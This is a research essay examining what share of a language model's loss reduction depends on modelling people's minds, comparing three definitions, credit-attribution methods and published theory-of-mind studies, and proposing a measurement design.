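Simple rules can identify repeated pairs and closing brackets, but they can't easily identify phrases that state a fact. Some researchers have instead asked a language model to mark the relevant tokens.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used this approach to separate specific facts from general language ability. GPT-4o marked facts, such as the date and place of Napoleon's birth, in 1,000 documents. The researchers filtered these examples and used them to train a smaller model, which then labelled about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They moved the facts to a database and left the corresponding tokens out of the training loss, so that a new model trained on this text would learn to look facts up.

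A model with 382 million parameters scored 12.8% for factual accuracy in its biographies with the database switched off, compared with 31.9% with it on and 14.0% for an ordinary model. On a separate test of completing factual statements, it still scored 38.5% without the database, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. It had therefore learned many facts despite the labels. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only simple facts about named things and leaves some knowledge in the model's weights.

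*Co-LMLM* (2026) extends the approach to facts that don't fit a fixed format. Gemini 3.1 Pro marks passages and writes a question for each one, and smaller models trained on its examples label the remaining text. Each question must specify the information needed at that point without revealing the fact.

Both projects use the labels to change training, but a researcher could also use them to divide loss, by comparing an ordinary model with a word-frequency baseline on the marked tokens and adding up the difference in loss. This would give the loss reduction on tokens that state facts, but not all of that reduction would come from knowing the facts. In "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, Corsica", a model that has just read "Ajaccio" can predict "Corsica" without knowing anything about Napoleon.

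## What it would mean for loss to depend on modelling minds

A language model could label tokens that depend on someone's state of mind, much as it labels facts. But the researchers would first have to decide what "depend" means. There are at least three reasonable definitions:

- The labelled-token measure adds up the loss reduction on tokens that a reader judges to need an inference about what someone believes, wants or feels.
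- The removal measure is the rise in loss when researchers switch off the parts of the model that make such inferences.
- The hidden-information measure is how much more predictable the next token would be to someone who also knew the writer's state of mind.

In symbols, the hidden-information measure is

H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,M)

where Y is the next token, X is the context and M is the writer's state of mind. H is the average uncertainty that remains for the best possible predictor.

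The definitions give different results for the story of Tom's keys, where the loss on "drawer" falls from 10 bits to nearly zero. The labelled-token measure counts almost all 10 bits. The removal measure gives less than 1 bit, because a model that couldn't track Tom's belief could still narrow the answer to the drawer or the basket. The hidden-information measure gives almost nothing, even if M includes Tom's state of mind, because the story already makes his belief clear.

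### Inferring a state of mind and being told it

The hidden-information measure is the most precise of the three, but it measures what the context leaves hidden, not what a model has worked out from it. An example from Andreas shows the difference. He imagines an encyclopedia in which each article has a single author, who belongs to one of three equally common types. A-type authors believe the statements on one list, B-type authors believe those on another, and O-type authors believe both lists, even where they contradict each other.

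Assume that the lists are equally long and don't overlap, and that authors choose statements at random from what they believe. The table shows the uncertainty, in bits, about which list the next statement will come from.

| Statements so far | Given the context | Given the context and the author's type | Gain from being told the type | Saved by inferring it from the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
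| None | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| One from list A | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Four, all from list A | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The last column compares the best predictor with one that always gives each list a 50% chance. As evidence about the author grows, inference reduces loss more, and being told the answer reduces it less. The hidden-information measure is therefore largest where the model has no evidence about the author.

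Any gain from knowing M would come out of H(Y|X), the irreducible loss, which training on the same contexts can't remove, so it isn't a share of the loss reduction either.

The result also depends on how much M includes. In the framework Andreas uses, people's beliefs and desires lead them to intend to communicate something, and that intention leads to the text. Knowing only that a writer is annoyed might make the text slightly easier to predict, but if M included the exact sentence the writer intends to type, it would remove nearly all the uncertainty, and almost the whole irreducible loss would count as mind-dependent.

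### Six test cases

The table gives plausible answers for six kinds of token. They are judgements, not measurements.

| Token | Labelled-token measure | Removal measure | Hidden-information measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word after "I think" | Probably counts it | Small | Small |
| An opinion in a reply to an argument | Counts it | Moderate | Large if the speaker is new |
| "drawer" in Tom's story | Counts it in full | Under 1 bit | Near zero |
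| A typing error | Leaves it out | Small | Small |
| The next step in a proof | Probably leaves it out | Small | Depends on how many steps are possible |
| A price in a price list | Leaves it out | Near zero | Large if M includes the intended price |

A model can often predict the word after "I think" from grammar alone, as it can with "that" after "believed". A reader might still label that word as depending on modelling minds, because "I think" introduces a belief.

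In an argument, a model can use someone's earlier comments to predict which side they will take. The model has no such comments from a person who has just joined, so knowing their view would help a lot. Surface patterns also help, since replies in arguments often begin with "No" or "But".

A person's typing errors don't come from anything they meant to say. After seeing several errors, a model may predict more. This requires estimating how carefully the person types, but not what they believe or want. Whether making that estimate counts as modelling a mind depends on the definition of M.

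Logic limits which steps in a proof are valid, but often leaves several to choose from. Knowing the mathematician's plan would help predict which one comes next, unless only one step is possible.

### Minds in the data and minds in the model

Dependence in the data differs from dependence in the model. For example, the price list depends on a mind because a shopkeeper chose the prices, perhaps to undercut a rival. But a model might predict those prices without representing the shopkeeper, using what apples usually cost and the fact that many prices end in 99.

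A model can also represent a mental state that nobody had when the text was produced. Andreas notes that some training text comes from automated processes without intentions. When a computer sends the message "We're sorry for the delay", there may be nobody feeling sorry at that moment, but a model might predict the words using the same internal features it uses for human apologies.

The state of the world complicates the distinction further. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a capable language model can't simulate only the author of a text, because what people write depends on their surroundings. When a reporter writes that a team lost 3–1, she writes it because she believes it, and she believes it because it happened. A model could predict the score by tracking either the match or her belief. The two predictions differ only when her belief about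 the score is wrong. This is why psychologists use stories like Tom's, in which the character's belief is false.

Even these stories don't show how a model reaches its answers. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish giving the same answers as people from using the same computation. (Theory of mind is the ability to reason about other people's mental states.) In one of their examples, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model might correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens.

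The objection is older than language models. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, discuss experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee avoided food that a dominant one had watched someone hide. The low-ranking animal might have reasoned that the other knew where the food was, or it might have learned that dominant animals go after food if they were present and facing it when it was hidden. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. They argue that more controls of the same kind wouldn't help, because any inference about what another animal knows has to start from observable behaviour, and that behaviour could support the prediction by itself.

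They suggest letting a chimpanzee wear two buckets, a red one that blocks its vision and a blue one that it can see through. The chimpanzee then sees people wearing the buckets for the first time. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it has probably used its own experience to infer that this person can see. This test would be hard to adapt for language models because their training text describes an enormous range of situations. Any theory about unobserved causes has to compete with rules that merely summarise the observations, and Halina argues in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* that this difficulty is not peculiar to research on animal minds.

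The imaginary encyclopedia has the same ambiguity. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and could read the author's type from its internal activity at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. If the lists don't overlap, a rule that checks only whether the first five statements came from one list or both would identify the type 97.9% of the time. The network could be representing a kind of author or tallying which lists the statements came from, and in such a simple world there may be no difference between the two.

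Researchers can't use loss to distinguish between these explanations, because two models whose probabilities match on every token have the same loss, however they compute those probabilities. The removal measure does depend on the model's internals, but to use it researchers must first decide whether a rule like "people look where they last left things" counts as a mechanism for modelling minds.

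### The order problem

Even if everyone agreed on which machinery counts as modelling minds, its share of the reduction in loss could depend on what else the model knows. In an invented example, the token to be predicted is an opinion word in an online argument about a film. Its loss is 6 bits for a model that can neither follow the topic nor infer the speaker's attitude, 3 bits with either skill alone, and 2 bits with both. Inferring the attitude therefore saves 3 bits if the model can't follow the topic, but only 1 bit if it can.

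If the model learns to infer attitudes first, this skill lowers the loss from 6 bits to 3. If the model learns it last, the skill lowers the loss from 3 bits to 2. Its share of the 4 bits saved is 75% in the first order and 25% in the second. The removal measure gives the lower figure, because switching off a skill in a finished model measures only what that skill adds to all the others.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, describe the same problem for the inputs to a prediction. Some methods test each input alone, which understates inputs that work best in combination. Others remove one input at a time, which makes two interchangeable inputs both look useless. Covert and colleagues use Shapley averaging instead, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. For N skills, the credit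 for skill i is

credit(i) = (1/N!) × sum over all orders of (loss before adding i − loss after adding i)

There are N! possible orders. With two skills there are only two, so inferring attitudes gets (3 + 1)/2 = 2 bits, or 50%.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out the conditions that make this the only possible division of the total:

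- Two skills that always make equal contributions get equal credit.
- A skill that never changes the loss gets none.
- Credits calculated separately for two sets of tokens add up to the credit for both sets together.

The last condition suits loss well, because the total loss is a sum over tokens. Shapley averaging thus determines how to divide a known total among a fixed list of skills without favouring any order of adding them.

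It doesn't settle which skills belong on the list. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one input changes the credit for the others. If a researcher listed the ability to follow the topic twice, the credit for inferring attitudes would fall from 50% to about 42%, although the model's predictions would be the same. Listing the ability to infer attitudes twice instead would raise its combined credit to about 58%.

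It also doesn't settle whether every order should count equally. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) lets researchers give some orders more weight to take account of known causes. If a model could infer attitudes only after learning to follow the topic, researchers might count only the order in which following the topic comes first, which would give inferring attitudes 25%.

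The loss without a skill may also depend on whether the model was trained without it or had it disabled after training. Treating the writer's state as an extra input would cause another problem. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that Shapley values can credit inputs that a model doesn't use, because they correlate with inputs that it does. The shopkeeper's intentions could therefore get credit for predictions that a model based entirely on typical prices.

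In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (2006) objects to dividing credit between causes that interact. He argues that when two people lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting how many each one laid, but when one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. By this reasoning, the 50% in the film argument is a fair convention, not a fact about how much of the prediction came from each skill.

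Researchers could report the overlap instead of dividing it. Partial information decomposition separates the information two sources give about a target into shared information, information unique to each source, and synergy, which is available only from both together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy with an encrypted letter and a second letter containing instructions for decrypting it. Two copies of an unencrypted letter would share all their information.

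The four average losses in the film example, treated as measures of information, don't determine how much the two skills overlap. The skills might share 2 bits and add 1 bit each. Or they might share 3 bits, add nothing individually, and provide 1 more bit only when combined (synergy). In both cases, each skill alone provides 3 bits and the two together provide 4. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed ways to define the split, with no consensus on which is best. Some of the properties researchers want from a definition can't all hold at once.

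### Why modelling minds is unlikely to be one quantum

A single quantum for modelling minds would reduce some of these problems, but the tasks vary. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024) explain in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* that even a simple false-belief story involves perception, belief, desire and emotion. Tom last saw his keys in the drawer, so he believes they are there. He wants them, so he looks, and he will be surprised when they are gone. Other predictions need only some of these inferences. Continuing "She opened the present and" might require inferring an emotion but not a false belief.

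Tests on people also suggest that theory of mind consists of several abilities. Montgomery and colleagues gave 207 adults a set of theory-of-mind tests and found mostly very weak correlations between them. An earlier study they cite found correlations ranging from −0.115 to 0.125. *Empirical Failures of the Claim* reports an average correlation of 0.089, across 27 samples, between a test of interpreting remarks in stories and a test of reading expressions from photographs of eyes.

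Low correlations don't prove that the abilities are separate. If nearly all adults share a basic ability, differences in their scores may come from vocabulary or attention instead. Montgomery and colleagues also found that three of the tests, which all involve explaining characters' actions in some kind of story, had a common factor. The abilities may also divide differently in language models than in people.

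Still, if quanta exist, those for modelling minds are probably spread across the learning order. A model might learn early to recognise that an insulted character is angry, and much later to work out what one spy thinks another knows. Many of the relevant tokens would also be polygenic, because predicting them would depend on vocabulary and world knowledge too. The share of loss that depends on modelling minds would then be a sum over many skills, and could change as models improve.

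### How a small share can go with a large role

Mean loss measures prediction error in bits, regardless of how much each prediction matters. If someone asks whether to stop taking their medicine and the answers "yes" and "no" seem equally likely, predicting the right one reduces the loss on that word by only 1 bit.

Product reviews show how small the share can be. Suppose half of all reviews are favourable and half unfavourable, and a review has 500 tokens with an average loss of 3 bits per token, or 1,500 bits in total. Giving a predictor the writer's attitude in advance can reduce this total by at most 1 bit on average, because a choice between two equally likely attitudes contains only 1 bit of information. That is less than 0.1% of the loss, however strongly the attitude affects the text.

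The removal measure would give a larger figure. Suppose 20 of the words could each have been either favourable or unfavourable, like "great" and "awful". A model that infers the attitude from the first such word has a loss of 1 bit on that word and almost nothing on the other 19, while a model that can't infer attitudes has a loss of 1 bit on each of the 20. The difference is about 19 bits, which is only about 1.3% of the total even though the attitude determines whether the review recommends the product.

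A small part of a network can also control an important property of the text it writes. Andreas describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and predicted this with 92% accuracy on film reviews. The researchers could control whether the network wrote positive or negative reviews by fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value.

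The share of loss may matter even less once a model becomes an assistant. If assistants are simulated characters, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose, a skill that saves very few bits on web pages could affect almost every answer.

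## Measurements that bear on the mind-dependent share

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the mind-dependent share under any of the three definitions. Researchers have measured several related things, such as how much better a model predicts people's writing when given their earlier posts, when models begin to pass false-belief tests, and what happens when they disable the parts of a model that respond to stories about minds. Most of these studies report test scores rather than loss, and few give even a one-sided limit on the share.

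### Giving a model the writer's earlier posts

In *Human Language Modeling*, Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022) trained a model called HaRT on Facebook posts and tweets from 96,000 people and tested it on 2,000 others. HaRT reads each person's posts in date order, in blocks of 1,024 tokens. It predicts each token from the earlier text in the block and a "user state", a list of numbers that summarizes the person's previous blocks and that HaRT updates after each one.

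HaRT's perplexity on the test posts was 26.11, over 46% lower than that of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same collection. The difference is about 0.62 nats (0.9 bits) per token, roughly a sixth of the GPT-2 model's loss.

Much of this gain may be unrelated to anyone's state of mind. The researchers trained GPT-2 on one message at a time, so it had almost no context at the start of each message. HaRT could use the earlier messages to learn the writer's usual subjects, friends' names, spelling habits and favourite links. After fine-tuning, HaRT did well at detecting opinions and sentiment, so the user state probably contains some information about attitudes, but we can't tell how much of the 0.62 nats comes from that information.

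The result bears on the hidden-information measure because earlier posts are evidence about the writer's state, M. If M includes everything in the writer's head, including interests and verbal habits, and the posts help only by revealing M, then a perfect predictor's gain from reading the posts is a lower bound on its gain from knowing M. If M includes only beliefs, wants and feelings, the posts also reveal things outside M, and the lower bound fails. In that case, 0.62 nats is a rough ceiling on what HaRT gained by inferring those states from earlier posts. The whole mind-dependent share could be larger, because a model can also infer a writer's mood or opinion from the current message.

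A better comparison would give one model the same amount of text from either the writer or someone else who posts about the same subjects. This would remove the advantage of a longer context and most of the effect of topic. To separate style from opinion, researchers could then compare the writer's earlier posts that reveal their view of the current subject with those that don't.

A web address is a cruder clue to the writer. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) introduced MeCo, a method that puts each page's address before its text during training. Its main result is that a model needs less data to reach a given benchmark performance, which doesn't measure how much of the loss depends on the writer. The amount of information in an address also limits how much it can help. If a page could have come from any of a million equally common sites, naming the site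 provides at most 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token over a page of 1,000 tokens. Most of that information is probably about topic, genre and layout.

### Separating character from current state in simulated agents

Topic and style are easier to exclude in a simulation. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a network that predicts the actions of simulated agents. One part of the network summarises an agent's behaviour in past episodes (its "character"), and another summarises the agent's behaviour so far in the current episode (its "mental state"). The table shows the loss on the agent's next action, with and without each part.

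| Information about the agent | Agents seen in training | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Character only | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Mental state only | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Both, but with mental-state summaries swapped between agents | 1.16 | 1.20 |

For new agents, the two summaries together reduce the loss by 0.39, or about a third. The mental-state summary reduces it by 0.14 on its own and by 0.13 when added to the character summary, so the order hardly matters. For agents seen in training, the mental-state summary reduces the loss by 0.31 on its own but by only 0.12 when added to the character summary, because the two summaries contain much of the same information.

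The last row shows that studies that disable parts of a model can overstate how much those parts reduce the loss. Swapping the mental-state summaries raises the loss on new agents by 0.47, more than three times the 0.13 difference between the full network and one trained without that summary. Wrong information about an agent is worse than none, and a network that never had the summary would have learned to rely on other clues. These figures also don't apply to language, where most tokens are much less directly related to someone's goals than an agent's next move is.

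### When models begin to pass false-belief tests

If models learned to reason about beliefs only after most of their loss reduction had happened, that would limit how much of the reduction could depend on this ability. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested saved copies of Pythia and Olmo2 models from different points in training. In one of their stories, David stores wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is away or while he watches. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The model is correct if it gives a higher probability to the location that fits David's knowledge than to the other location.

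The Pythia models, trained on 299 billion tokens, performed at about chance at every size tested, up to 12 billion parameters. The smallest Olmo2 model, with 1 billion parameters, also failed to improve despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the Olmo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in the main stage of training, so both size and data mattered.

The word "thinks" also easily led the 13-billion-parameter model into errors. The table averages the model's accuracy over the training checkpoints, including those from the long period before the ability appeared.

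| Ending | David's belief is false | David's belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 50.3% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 78.1% |

"Thinks" pushed the model towards the original location whether or not David had seen the move. The average over true and false beliefs is 59% with "thinks" and 54% without it, so a score on false beliefs alone would make the model look much better with "thinks" and much worse without it. The model even preferred the original location when asked where Marta thinks the item is, although she had moved it herself.

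Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same stories to 41 open models. The predictions of 14 of them (34%) depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The best models were 74.5% accurate, compared with 82.7% for people. Of the three properties tested, only the number of parameters predicted accuracy, which rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase. People were also more likely to choose the original location after "thinks", so this bias doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks a concept of belief. Trott and colleagues did not test closed frontier models, which may well do better.

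### Why late learning does not give the share

A skill can appear late for several reasons, and they have different implications for its share of the loss:

- **It may be rare.** Most characters and writers have true beliefs about where things are, so few tokens depend on a false one. The skill would then account for little of the loss reduction unless it saved many bits each time.
- **It may be hard to learn.** A model might encounter many useful examples but need a large network or a lot of training to exploit them. Its share could then be substantial once the model had learned it.
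- **It may depend on other skills.** Rivière and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter model generally learned where objects were before it could track beliefs about them, as we would expect if belief reasoning builds on following the story. But the model still struggled to identify who had first put the object away, which a person would need to know to work out who believes what.

Minniti and colleagues define a quantum's priority as its frequency divided by its difficulty, which has the same ambiguity. A skill learned late has a low ratio, but this could be because the skill is rare, difficult, or both.

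The tests may also make learning seem to happen later than it did. Suppose the probability of the correct location rises from 20% to 45% while that of the wrong location falls from 80% to 55%. The loss on the right answer halves, from 2.3 bits to 1.2, but the model still fails the test. A further rise to 55% lowers the loss by only 0.3 bits, but the model now passes.

The Pythia result still gives a limited upper bound, because those models achieved their whole reduction in loss without being able to pass these false-belief tests reliably. For the larger Olmo2 models, the ability's contribution as a late addition would be at most roughly the fall in mean loss after it appeared, not counting any benefit it had before the models could pass. This limit applies to something close to the removal measure and covers only false beliefs. The labelled-token measure would also count predicting that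 an insulted character will be angry, which may be a much earlier skill.

### Disabling weights linked to false beliefs

One could apply the removal measure directly by disabling a model's machinery for modelling minds and measuring the loss on ordinary text. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published attempt. Wu, Guo and colleagues scored each weight by its squared gradient, averaged over false-belief stories and matched controls. Changing a high-scoring weight is likely to affect the model's answers. They replaced the highest-scoring weights, at most 0.005% of each weight matrix, with the average of the other weights in that matrix.

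Their first version also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text, so they excluded weights that scored highly on a large collection of web pages. The table shows results for five of the base models. The losses are calculated from perplexity on Wikipedia articles, and the scores are averages over false-belief stories and controls.

| Model | Story score before and after | Perplexity before and after | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
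|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7% → 49.0% | 6.14 → 7.46 | 0.195 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% → 50.9% | 6.25 → 6.44 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.6% → 42.9% | 7.82 → 7.86 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.7% → 47.8% | 7.14 → 7.70 | 0.076 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% → 43.4% | 6.85 → 8.12 | 0.170 |

If a word-frequency baseline had a loss of 7 nats per token on this text, these rises would be between 0.1% and 4% of the loss reduction. The experiment can't show that the mind-dependent share falls in that range.

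Excluding weights that matter for general text makes the rise smaller. A model might use the same weights to predict dialogue on web pages and to follow a false-belief story, and the researchers would then have excluded them. Other features of the experiment make the rise too large. The selected weights affected how the models track word positions, and disabling them also made the models worse at repeating a passage. Some of the extra loss on Wikipedia could therefore come from worse copying.

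The damage wasn't specific to false beliefs either. In one test, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn. When the character had read only the label, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell only slightly, from 68.5% to 67.0%. When the character knew what the bag contained, the score fell from 94.5% to 69.0%. Because there are errors in both directions and no clear link to beliefs, the rise in loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mind-dependent share.

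### Disabling units that respond to minds

Other studies choose the parts to disable more carefully, but measure the effect only on tests. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compares the activity of 20 models on stories that require reasoning about minds with their activity on control stories. In one control story, a printed bus timetable is out of date. The model has to distinguish the printed departure time from the actual one, as it would distinguish a false belief from the truth, but the story doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

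The researchers zeroed up to 1% of the units, choosing those whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story. Accuracy fell on questions about mental states and about implied meaning, such as irony. It did not clearly fall on BLiMP, a grammar test, or SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

The fall on implied meaning was not clearly larger than the change on the two language tests, so these results are weaker evidence than they appear to be for separate machinery that could be removed without much effect on other text. In the statistical analysis, disabling the chosen units had an effect of 0.25 on mental-state questions, only 0.06 more than disabling the same number of units that barely distinguished the stories. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from disabling any units, whichever they are. Disabling the chosen units also had a similar effect on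 entity tracking, the ability to follow what happens to objects in a text. If the same units support both abilities, the rise in loss from disabling them would overstate how much modelling minds contributes.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for separate machinery in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition", each followed by a question about how Ali feels. For each task, they found the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that seemed to matter most for the difference in answers. They then replaced these neurons' activity with that from the opposite prompt and tested the model on the other tasks.

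| Neurons from tasks in | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same area | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Social reasoning had the weakest effect within its own area, and the difference from other areas was not statistically significant for social reasoning alone. The neurons behind one social task apparently matter only modestly for another, which fits the view that modelling minds is several skills. An estimate based on disabling the neurons for one task would then miss most of the other skills. Disabling more neurons doesn't solve this, because accuracy also falls in other areas. In one of the models, increasing the fraction of neurons disabled to 5% cut accuracy by an average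 of 43 points on tasks in the same area and by nearly 17 points elsewhere.

Simple associations may also be enough for some of the tasks, since a model can link winning with joy without working out what Ali wanted. Disabling the neurons behind such an association would remove part of the ability to model minds only if that ability is defined broadly enough to include the association.

### Building a model with a social module

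Researchers could build a model with a separate place for the machinery so that they don't have to search for it. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, copied each layer of a small language model four times to create modules for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. GPT-4o assigned each sentence in about 3,000 training examples to one module. A small network then learned to send each token to one module, and the whole model trained on 939,000 further examples.

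Removing a module made the model worse on benchmarks in the matching area, while removing the least relevant module often improved the score. For a removal measure, someone would have to switch off the social module and record the loss on ordinary text. The result could still be too low, because the other modules started as copies of the same layers and could partly replace it. It could also be too high, because the social module may handle ordinary grammar and vocabulary in the sentences sent to it. The module's boundary is also not very clear. When AlKhamissi and colleagues searched for the relevant units with a standard theory-of-mind test from neuroscience, the test did not pick out the social module. They attribute this to the small number of test stories.

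*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) added expertise by fine-tuning models for six areas, including social reasoning. Each model improved most on text from its own area. Perplexity fell by 22% to 40% on average, or about 0.25 to 0.5 nats per token. This drop is a difference between two models on selected text, and it includes gains from learning that text's vocabulary and format. It therefore doesn't bound the mind-dependent share on ordinary text under any of the definitions.

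### The argument from the last fractions of a bit

In his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen makes a more theoretical argument that modelling minds must become important as the loss approaches its floor. He points out that models quickly learn letter frequencies, common words and grammar. The remaining errors are harder to eliminate, and include losing track of whether a character is alive or failing to follow a dinner at which everyone is scheming. On this view, a model can remove the last fractions of a bit only by understanding what it reads, including the people in it. Han and colleagues give the similar example of predicting a word near the end of a detective novel, which may require deduction, an understanding of the suspects' motives, and a grasp of how a bullet could have passed through a window.

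The argument is plausible as a claim about what a nearly perfect predictor must be able to do. A model that couldn't infer motives would predict some tokens less well, and training would reward any improvement. The late appearance of false-belief reasoning is consistent with this.

A model can need a skill to reach the floor even if that skill accounts for little of the remaining gap. Suppose a model's loss is 0.05 bits per token above the floor. One token in 200 depends on a rare fact the model doesn't know, which adds 8 bits of loss each time, or 0.04 bits per token overall. Another 2% of tokens depend on motives the model fails to infer, which adds 0.5 bits each time, or 0.01 bits per token overall. To reach the floor, the model has to learn both the facts and how to infer the motives, but the facts account for 80% of the gap.

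The real proportions are unknown, but there are good reasons to expect many facts and formatting conventions in the tail, because there are far more obscure names, dates, product codes and markup styles than any model has memorised, and each is useful on few tokens. The quanta theory predicts a long tail of very rare quanta but doesn't specify what they are. A tail made up largely of subtle inferences about people would fit the loss curve equally well.

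The argument therefore gives no upper or lower bound. It also concerns the remaining loss, while the mind-dependent share is a fraction of the loss already removed. Researchers could test it by labelling the tokens on which a stronger model does better than a weaker one and comparing the gaps.

### A direct measurement

A direct estimate could combine labels with changes to the context. The following design measures the reduction in loss that information about mental states gives a model with all its other skills, so its result should be closer to the removal measure than to the labelled-token measure.

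1. **Sample and label tokens.** Researchers draw tokens at random from the model's training mix, keeping each kind of text in proportion. Several people and language models, who don't know the model's losses, mark the tokens that seem to depend on what someone believes, wants or feels. They label individual tokens, since marking a whole 20-token sentence for one relevant word would inflate the count 20 times.
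2. **Remove the mental-state cue.** In Tom's story, an edited version would leave out whether he was present when Marta moved the keys. The gain is the rise in loss on the original next word, "drawer". The edit should leave Tom's knowledge open instead of reversing it, because misleading information can cost more than missing information, as it did when *Machine Theory of Mind* swapped its summaries.
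3. **Subtract a matched control.** Any edit can disturb a prediction by making the text less natural. A second version therefore loses a detail of similar length that has nothing to do with Tom's knowledge, such as the weather. Separate stories about out-of-date timetables or photographs would test whether the gain comes from beliefs or from keeping track of old and new facts.
4. **Repeat with several models.** Some training runs may learn a skill that others miss, so researchers should report the spread of the gains as well as the average.

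If 2% of tokens depend on mental states and the average gain on each is 1.5 bits, the contribution is

0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 bits per token

The table assumes that 2% of tokens are mind-dependent. The third column multiplies the labelled fraction by the 1.5-bit gain found on clear cases. The last column instead uses the gain measured across all labelled tokens, assuming that the gain is zero on tokens labelled by mistake. With a total loss reduction of 6 bits per token, the mind-dependent share would be 0.5%. All these figures are invented, but they show how sensitive the result is to labelling errors.

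| Labelling errors | Fraction labelled | Using 1.5 bits for every labelled token | Measuring each token's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Misses 20% of relevant tokens | 1.6% | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Wrongly labels 1% of other tokens | 3.0% | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| Both of the above | 2.6% | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| Misses 20% and wrongly labels 5% | 6.5% | 0.098 | 0.024 |

Labelling irrelevant tokens as relevant distorts the estimate more than missing relevant ones, because irrelevant tokens are much more common. A labeller who wrongly marks just 5% of irrelevant tokens as relevant adds three of them for every relevant token found, which more than triples the estimate. Measuring the gain on each token avoids most of this error but requires a separate pair of edits for each token.

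If that is too expensive, researchers can correct the labelled fraction instead:

true fraction = (labelled fraction − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the fourth row of the table, this gives (2.58% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 2%, as it should. But if the researchers know only that the false-positive rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the estimated contribution could be anywhere from 0.021 to 0.039 bits per token. If two labellers made mistakes independently, requiring them to agree would remove nearly all the false positives, but it would also reduce the detection rate from 80% to 64%. Language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, so requiring them to agree would remove fewer false positives.

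Small gains on unlabelled tokens could matter even more. A writer's mood may slightly change the probability of many ordinary words that a reader would not mark as depending on it. An average gain of 0.02 bits on the unlabelled 98% of tokens would add almost 0.02 bits per token when averaged over all tokens, two thirds as much as the labelled tokens contribute. Researchers would therefore also have to edit the contexts of a random sample of unlabelled tokens. If the measured gain had a standard deviation of 1 bit across tokens, a sample of 10,000 would give a standard error of 0.01 bits, barely small enough to distinguish an average gain of 0.02 from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.002 would take 250,000 tokens, each with an edited context and a matched control.
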